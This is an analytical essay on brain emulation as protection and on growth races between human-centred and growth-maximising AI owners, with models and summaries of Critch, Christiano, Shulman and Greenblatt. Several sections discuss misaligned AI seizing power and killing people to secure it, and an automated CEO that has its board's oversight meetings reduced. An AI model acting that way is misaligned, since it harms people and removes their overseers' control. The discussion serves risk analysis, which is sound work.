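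A good connectome is not enough to emulate a brain. In 2024, researchers at Berkeley used the fly connectome to model the whole brain and fed it simulated sugar signals. The neurons that became active largely matched those in real flies. But Schons pointed out in *Building Brains on a Computer* that most of the virtual brain was silent, and that the model could not fly, court or learn. In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems showed a version of this model steering a simulated fly's body. The company had connected a few of the brain's outputs to ready-made controllers for the legs, so the demonstration does not show that the brain model can produce walking by itself.

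Chinese researchers have simulated a network the size of a human brain, with 86 billion simple neurons, on about 14,000 graphics processors. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, and it doesn't copy any particular person's brain. The researchers inferred the wiring from brain scans divided into 3-millimetre cubes, each of which would contain about two million neurons on average.

The main obstacle to emulating a human brain is data. To set the strength of each connection between neurons correctly, researchers want recordings of living neurons as well as images of dead ones. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. In mice, light scatters too much for microscopes to see individual cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Human emulation will therefore probably depend on working out what neurons do from how they look,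 which nobody can yet do reliably. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an online analysis, treats this inference as a separate problem from scanning.

Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome, in 1986, cost $16,500 per neuron, and that recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. A 2023 study for the Wellcome Trust estimated that checking a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks researchers could map the whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, thanks to better software, a gel that enlarges the tissue, and protein labels that give neurons different colours. He wants more funding for this work, so his estimate may be optimistic.

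Even so, emulation would be a very expensive way to protect everyone. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the review, shows costs falling towards $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, mapping one person would cost:

86 billion × $1 = $86 billion.

On a pessimistic estimate, a sealed shelter might cost $1 million per person. To match that, mapping would have to become another 86,000 times cheaper, which means halving in cost about 16 times. The cost has halved roughly every five years since 1986, so this would take more than 80 years at the same pace.

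Forecasts of the first human emulation vary widely. Schons thinks it plausible in the next few decades. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) found a significant chance that it would arrive before 2064 if it is feasible. The median neuroscientist in Zeleznikow-Johnston's survey expected it around 2125. But these forecasts mostly assume that people do the research. Buterin noted that the *AI 2027* scenario has mind uploading available by 2029. AI able to double the world's industry every year could presumably speed up neuroscience too, though experiments on living brains would still take time.

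### Would the copy be the same person?

If a surgeon replaced one of your neurons with an electronic part that did exactly the same job, you would surely survive. If the surgeon then replaced the rest one at a time, you would end up with an electronic brain, yet it is hard to say which replacement would kill you. The molecules in your body already change over the years, so what makes you the same person may be the pattern of your memories and character, which an emulation could keep.

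The case against an emulation being you is easiest to see if the scan leaves your brain intact. You would walk out of the laboratory, and the emulation would start running somewhere else. If someone then offered to shoot you painlessly, you would probably refuse, even though the emulation would carry on. Destroying your brain during the scan doesn't seem to make the emulation any more you. A laboratory could also run two emulations from one scan, and they couldn't both be you, because they would be two different people.

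Some philosophers reply that strict survival doesn't matter as long as a future person has your memories and plans. But in David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death, and 28% the view that it would be survival.

An emulation might also have no experiences at all. John Searle argued that a computer simulating a mind doesn't think, just as a computer simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. The usual reply is that a mind is a way of processing information, so a perfect copy of the processing would be a mind. An emulation would say it was conscious whether or not it was, because it would copy whatever makes people say they are conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom listed consciousness and personal identity as the highest levels of success for an emulation, but set them aside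 as too poorly understood.

Competition would make this problem worse. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, by Linssen and Koene, describes a trade-off between how well an emulation performs and what it costs to collect the data and run it. An owner facing competition would want the cheaper version. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It could write in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that was not in the diary, it would probably invent one. Relatives who talked to it only occasionally might not notice.

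A human-centered owner could reasonably offer emulation to people who believed they would survive it, but it would not count as protection for those who believed it would kill them, and no experiment could prove them wrong.

### Would people be choosing freely?

People often make permanent decisions under pressure without anyone calling those decisions forced. A patient with a gangrenous leg may have to choose between amputation and death, and doctors still treat the patient's consent as valid. If the air were becoming poisonous, forbidding people to become emulations could leave them to die. It would also be odd to respect someone's choice to move to a shelter but not their choice to move to a computer.

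The comparison with amputation fails if the party offering the escape caused the danger. A person who signs a contract at gunpoint has chosen to sign, but courts will not enforce the contract for the person holding the gun. A growth maximizer that ruined the air and then sold places on its computers would be in a similar position to the person with the gun. A human-centered owner who did not cause the pollution would have a better claim to be offering help. But if that owner could have kept the air clean and gave up because emulation was cheaper, the owner would be partly responsible for people having to make the choice.

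A useful test is whether people who refuse emulation would still be safe. Protecting them would be expensive. If nine tenths of the world's people became emulations, the other 800 million would still need a livable climate, and maintaining it would cost about as much as it would for eight billion. The owner would save a lot on food and shelter, but very little on protecting the atmosphere until nearly everyone had accepted emulation. The owner would therefore have a strong reason to press the last few to accept it.

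Parents would have to decide for their children, who could not consent, without knowing whether the decision would save or kill them. In *AI 2027*, robots scan the brains of the dead without anyone's consent and keep copies for possible revival. No owner who cared about people would count this as protecting them, whatever the copies are worth.

### Copying and tampering

An emulated person could keep backups. Buterin suggested replacing the body with a humanoid robot and sending continuous backups to a different brand of robot on Mars, so that one fault could not destroy both. An attacker would then gain much less from being able to kill everyone on Earth.

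But whoever steals a backup has also captured a person. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simple models need 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per mouse neuron. At the same size per neuron, a human emulation would take up about 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. A thief with a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could copy two petabytes in less than two days. Unlike a kidnapper with a living prisoner, the thief could then run a thousand copies of the person, question them all and restart any that refused to talk.

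Encryption could protect an inactive backup, and a short digital fingerprint would reveal any change to it. A running emulation is harder to protect because the computer has to decrypt it to run it at any useful speed. It also changes constantly as the person learns, so a fingerprint couldn't distinguish a genuine new memory from a planted one. An attacker might make a human-centered owner slightly less interested in other people, and the owner might never notice.

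Emulations would also depend on electricity and chip factories, as machines do, so none would survive if every machine stopped. A population divided between bodies and computers would be harder to wipe out than either group alone, but it would require paying for both kinds of protection.

### Would emulated people still fall behind?

Emulated people would presumably still want free time, friends, pleasant surroundings and fair treatment, so they would spend some resources on things that don't produce growth. A growth maximizer would have no such wants. It could also run only the software each task needed, while a human emulation would include the parts of the brain that handle hunger and embarrassment.

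This need not matter much if AI does the work and the emulated people only own the results. If they always spent 5% of output on themselves, the handicap would be about as small as the one from pollution controls. If they spent a fixed amount, the handicap would soon be negligible, like the one from protecting a fixed number of buildings. So its size depends on whether people's wants grow with their wealth. Wants mostly have in the past, but people who knew they were in a race might agree to put off spending more.

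A more serious threat could come from competition among the emulated people. Suppose 1% of them are happy to copy themselves and work constantly, so their numbers double every year, while the other 99% double every two years. The first group would become the majority after about 13 years. *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a world like this, where most emulations are copies of fewer than a thousand very productive people and earn barely enough to keep running.

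Emulated people could also edit themselves. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an online essay, warns that an uploaded person could become extremely powerful by thinking faster and changing their own mind, while losing their connection to the rest of humanity. An owner might become a growth maximizer in order to keep up with one, first removing their wish for rest and later their concern for strangers. Emulated people could agree to limit copying and editing, but the agreement would put them at a disadvantage unless it also bound their rivals.

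## Would the cost of protecting people decide the competition?

An owner who protects people will usually grow more slowly than one who doesn't, whether those people live in bodies or on computers. If human-centered owners start with 99% of the world's resources, they could grow a few percent more slowly until industry used the Sun's whole output and still own nearly everything. They would be in more danger if some of them stopped caring about people.

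### The 2021 exchange

In the comments on Critch's production web story, Christiano asked why companies with obedient AI would stop serving their shareholders. Such a company could automate everything, trade with other automated companies and invest nearly all its profits, and its owners could still tell it to spend something on food or clean air. Christiano agreed that competition would make companies invest heavily, but he thought this gave no indication of what people would eventually do with the proceeds.

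Christiano also thought that investing a little less than a rival would hardly matter. In his example, people reinvest 99% of their income on average, and one owner reinvests 95%. He wrote that this owner's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Even that seems too pessimistic, since the share falls by only about 31% if growth is proportional to the fraction reinvested. He added that taxes and wars move far more wealth than this.

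Critch accepted that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, but he worried about the early years of rapid automation. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one of them, a group starts running companies purely for power, which makes the whole culture slightly more productive. The change is too gradual to alarm either government, but the small advantage could add up to a large one. The other culture eventually copies the group's methods to keep up, and the power-seekers on both sides can then cooperate.

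Christiano asked why the power-seekers would be more productive, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest for the future. He also doubted that power-seekers would cooperate especially well. An American manufacturer that gave its trade secrets to a Chinese one would lose money, even if the two shared the same values. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less. But companies whose owners cared about people could make the same deal, so his example doesn't explain why power-seekers would win.

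### Shulman's colonists

Christiano supported his claim about low costs with Shulman's essay *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). Shulman imagined two civilizations that start colonizing space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Both send out probes that travel to a star, copy themselves there and launch the copies towards other stars.

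The probes need a huge store of data to do this. Shulman guessed that instructions to create happy lives later might add a billionth to the data and slow the probes by perhaps a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Over an endless distance even that gap would become decisive, but the universe is expanding, so probes can only ever reach galaxies within some billions of light years. The Eudaimonians can spread at nearly full speed until they reach that limit, then use what they have claimed for happy lives.

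The economist Robin Hanson agreed in a comment, if the patient side controls a large part of the frontier at the start. He warned that waiting so long would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient person. Another reader pointed out that colonists must also be able to defend the stars they claim. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, which calls Shulman's reasoning the "convergent preemptive colonization argument", notes that some civilizations might object to expansion itself. A civilization that regarded its own probes as pollution would presumably send fewer.

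Shulman's essay only partly supports Christiano. Its Eudaimonians can postpone happiness, and the probes carry no living people, whereas a human-centered owner has to provide drinking water from the start. Human fragility imposes its costs early, while people and industry still share Earth's atmosphere. Shulman's argument therefore applies best to the long run, which Critch had already conceded.

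### A simple growth model

A small model can show how large a handicap must be to matter. The Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much energy as the world uses, so energy use could double about 44 times before it reached the Sun's total output.

Suppose human-centered owners start with 99% of the world's resources and growth maximizers with 1%. With a handicap of *h*, human-centered owners double 1 − *h* times for every doubling by the growth maximizers. After the growth maximizers have doubled 44 times:

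human-centered resources ÷ growth maximizers' resources = 99 × 2^(−44*h*).

With a 3% handicap, human-centered owners lose about 1.3 doublings. Their lead falls from 99:1 to about 40:1, so they still hold 97.5% of the total.

| Handicap | Final share, starting with 99% | Starting with 90% | Starting with 50% | Doublings before a 99% majority becomes a minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97.5% | 78% | 29% | 221 |
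| 10% | 82% | 30% | 5% | 66 |
| 20% | 18% | 2% | 0.2% | 33 |
| 50% | 0.002% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | 13 |

In the model, the handicap never changes, and both sides reinvest everything they don't spend on protection. Both can reach new land and energy equally easily. Nobody trades, taxes, steals, fights or changes sides. If industry doubled every year, the race would last 44 years. At the recent growth rate of world energy use, it would last more than a thousand years, and these assumptions would surely fail long before then.

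The table also stops slightly early, after 44 doublings by the growth maximizers. With a 20% handicap, the two sides together would then be using only about 1% of the Sun's output, because the growth maximizers started with so little. If both kept growing until they used all of it, the human-centered share would fall from 18% to about 8%.

### A handicap that ends early

The handicap from keeping the Earth habitable probably wouldn't stay constant. Protecting people should cost most while industry is still on Earth. Once most industry has moved into space, looking after the Earth would be a small and roughly fixed expense. To test Critch's worry about the early years, the next table assumes the handicap lasts only for the growth maximizers' first six or ten doublings. Six doublings would take world energy use roughly to the point where waste heat warms the Earth by 2°C.

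| Handicap | Final share if it lasts 6 doublings | Final share if it lasts 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 96% |
| 50% | 93% | 76% |
| 100% (no growth at all) | 61% | 9% |

If human-centered owners started with 99% of everything and stopped growing while their rivals doubled six times, they would still own three fifths of the total. In this model, their final share depends only on their starting share and the total number of doublings they fall behind. A 99% majority can fall 6.6 doublings behind before it becomes a minority, a 90% majority 3.2, and a 60% majority only 0.6.

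Most of the protections considered so far would set the human-centered economy back by less than 6.6 doublings. If industry doubled every year, leaving all cropland to farmers would set it back by about a sixth of a doubling. Ordinary pollution equipment, which might slow growth by 4.5%, would set it back by less than half a doubling over the first ten doublings. Avoiding fossil fuels for six years might set it back by three doublings if better solar panels didn't become available. Together, these three protections would reduce the human-centered share from 99% to about 89%.

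The heat limit could be a bigger disadvantage than all of them. A rival willing to make the Earth uninhabitable might gain about four more doublings. If human-centered owners lost those as well, their share of the world's industry would fall to about a third. By then, everyone living outside a shelter would be dead, which would matter more than the lost share.

Costs that stay fixed as the economy grows, such as filters and food stores, matter much less. If they took 10% of the majority's starting output every year, forever, the majority would end up 10% smaller than it would have been without them, with 98.9% of the total instead of 99%. Even if they took 90% of starting output, the majority would end up with 91% of the total.

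### Owners who change sides

Critch's argument doesn't depend only on one group outgrowing another, since his power-seekers also spread when other people copy them. Suppose there is no handicap at all, but during each doubling, owners with 5% of the human-centered resources turn into growth maximizers. After 44 doublings:

99% × 0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 10%.

This is about as harmful as a constant 22% handicap. If only 1% switched in each doubling, the majority would keep about 64%. Both rates are invented, but they show why a slow change in what owners want could matter more than the cost of clean air.

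Critch described how such a change might happen inside a company. At first the automated chief executive regularly asks the board whether it approves of the company's direction. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer of them. The AI warns that it will then serve the board less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back meetings, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, perhaps partly because antitrust law discourages competitors from making one.

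Christiano thought an AI that needed constant supervision to keep it from drifting away from its owners' wishes was simply misaligned. He is right that most of this scenario wouldn't happen if AI is faithful, because the AI would keep to what its owners wanted without constant supervision. Another commenter asked why the automated chief executives wouldn't foresee the problem and arrange a deal among themselves. They might, if their owners let them, but if an owner has come to prefer winning, a faithful AI would help them win.

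In 2019, Christiano raised a related worry in the discussion of *The strategy-stealing assumption*: people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. In the same discussion, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that people may care less about the distant future than they would after more thought, so an AI that respects their present wishes may save too little. Christiano thought this would give unaligned AI a one-time advantage. In the growth model, a group with a large majority of resources could tolerate that, because losing half its resources once would reduce its share only from 99% to 98%. Repeated mistakes would be much worse, and Dai expected people to make all kinds of mistakes.

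### Cheap protection can still go unpaid

The lowest estimates of what it would take to spare people are about AI that nobody controls. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, considered what would happen if misaligned AI had seized all power. He thought that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He also thought that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, and that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

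An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore spare them. But Greenblatt expected about half of all living people to die after such a takeover, and put the chance of extinction at about 25%. For instance, an AI might kill people to secure its power before it had any industry that protecting them could slow down. He later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people, from about 25% to about 35%.

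Greenblatt's figure of a billionth applies to an owner who has no rivals and can wait. He made exceptions for a very impatient AI and for several AIs in an industrial race they couldn't agree to slow. In a race where everyone doubles yearly, a month's delay leaves a competitor about 6% smaller than its rivals, a loss 60 million times Greenblatt's figure. He and Critch could therefore both be right about the burden of protecting people, because Greenblatt's figure describes the end of the competition and Critch was worried about the beginning.

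In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply that an AI wouldn't necessarily spare people just because doing so would take few resources. Keeping a pile of 41 stones in your house would take almost no effort, but you probably don't do it. Most people also don't feed the nearest anthill, though a little sugar would give it plenty of food. An AI would need a reason to spare people, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it probably wouldn't have one.

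A reader of Greenblatt's notes made a similar argument using a shopping analogy. If a peach is worth $5 to you and an apple is worth 5 cents, you buy only peaches rather than filling 1% of your pantry with apples. An AI might likewise prefer a living Earth to a dead one but prefer an extra galaxy to a living Earth. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI would actually give up a billionth of its resources. He argued that people often care in this way, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The human example shows that such caring is possible, but it is weak evidence about minds that develop very differently from ours.

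Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a low cost doesn't give an owner a reason to protect people. But human-centered owners have that reason by definition, so they only need to be able to afford the protection. A growth maximizer wouldn't choose to spend even a trillionth of its resources on it. Greenblatt's estimate matters most for owners in between, who mainly want growth but would rather not kill anyone. They would probably spare the Earth if they had already won, but might not while still competing.

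Human-centered owners could also pay growth-maximizing rivals to wait. If those rivals held 2.5% of all resources, compensating them for a month's delay would cost everyone else about 0.15% of what they owned. But this could encourage other owners to threaten to ruin something unless they were paid.

### Industries that serve people

Critch became much more pessimistic between 2021 and 2024. In 2021 he gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century by giving up control over their technology and the safety of their industry. In 2024 he put the chance of extinction through industrial dehumanization at 50%, and the chance of extinction because people lost control of an early AI system at another 35%, leaving a 15% chance that people would survive. He expected four fifths of the 50% to fall in the 2030s. That is 40%, so the 44% in one version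 of his essay appears to be a mistake.

His reasons came partly from conversations with hundreds of colleagues. More than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, seemed to him willing to accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. He did not survey them, and people may say such things more easily than they would act on them.

Critch's remedy was to strengthen industries that serve people rather than machines, such as health care, farming, education, entertainment and environmental restoration. Companies that sell to people have a commercial reason to lobby for keeping them alive. He wanted humanity to influence its regulators the way a successful industry does, and to gain enough from AI over the following five years to keep pace with machines. He also helped start a health care company that uses AI to gather patients' medical records, research their questions and prepare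 them for appointments.

One reader of the essay asked how people could keep this influence over regulators without economic, political or military power. Critch answered that people must, almost by definition, keep some of that power to avoid extinction. That is true, but it doesn't explain how they would keep it. Another reader argued that machines can multiply so much faster than people that any industry serving only people would soon be too small to matter.

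A small industry can still have a lot of political influence. Farming produces less than 2% of the European Union's output, yet farm policy takes roughly 30% of the EU's budget. But European farmers can vote and block roads with tractors, and the governments they lobby depend on human voters. A health care industry might have much less influence over an owner with a robot army. Its interests also don't perfectly match its customers', since a company that treats lung disease can profit from dirty air. Critch's plan seems useful for slowing the loss of human influence, but it probably wouldn't stop a determined growth maximizer.

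One reader suggested working instead on what people know. People who strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power, so the harder task may be getting them to agree that extinction is approaching and on which policy would prevent it. AI could help with both, and if the damage were gradual, people might have years to use that help.

### Stopping a rival without outgrowing it

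If most power belongs to people who want to live, they don't have to win a growth race. Christiano noted that taxes usually move wealth from people who save a lot to people who save less. A 20% tax on growth maximizers' output would cancel a 20% handicap, and the revenue could help pay for protection. Rich countries already collect about a third of their output in taxes. Christiano thought the real dangers were war and a scramble for space in which nobody's property was secure, and that people should therefore consider what treaties could prevent them.

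Shulman applied this reasoning to governments. Leading powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Their AI advisers, if honest, would warn leaders that uncontrolled competition was about to kill everyone, including the leaders. At the time, the United States, its main allies and China produced roughly 60% of the world's output at market exchange rates. Shulman thought they were few enough to reach an agreement and rich enough to pay a large cost for safety while staying ahead of smaller competitors.

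Another commenter imagined governments trusting military AI that was obedient but bad at bargaining. The systems would commit to retaliating almost instantly, and a misjudged threat would start a war before anyone could stop it. Shulman replied that AI powerful enough to be given such control should also be able to foresee this danger and warn its owners. He admitted that America and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

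The human-centered majority would have limited time to act. If it had a constant 20% growth handicap, growth maximizers who started with a 1% share would pass 10% after about 17 doublings and half after 33. At 10%, they could exhaust the majority by attacking if the majority had to spend nine units to block each unit they spent. Human-centered owners should therefore plan on having at most 17 doublings, or only about seven if their handicap were 50%. If industry doubled every year, seven doublings would take seven years, which is less time than many treaties take to negotiate.

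Even a tiny minority could be too dangerous to stop if attacking is easy enough. One critic of the strategy-stealing assumption argued that a group with 0.25% of the world's resources would have a good chance of destroying humanity with a single surprise attack. The majority couldn't respond before the attack if it didn't know about the group, and no one would survive to respond afterward. Shulman's argument has the same weakness, and he acknowledged that it might fail if AI let small countries or companies match the great powers before anyone could prevent it.

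The philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to Shulman's Locusts in his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?" He concluded that the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competition from Locust-like owners, although imposing it would carry many risks. A commenter thought he was too worried. The commenter saw about an 80% chance that a claimed star system is easier to defend than to attack, and so estimated that letting Locusts spread freely would lose only about a fifth of the future's value. This argument is less reassuring on Earth, where the Locusts would share people's atmosphere.
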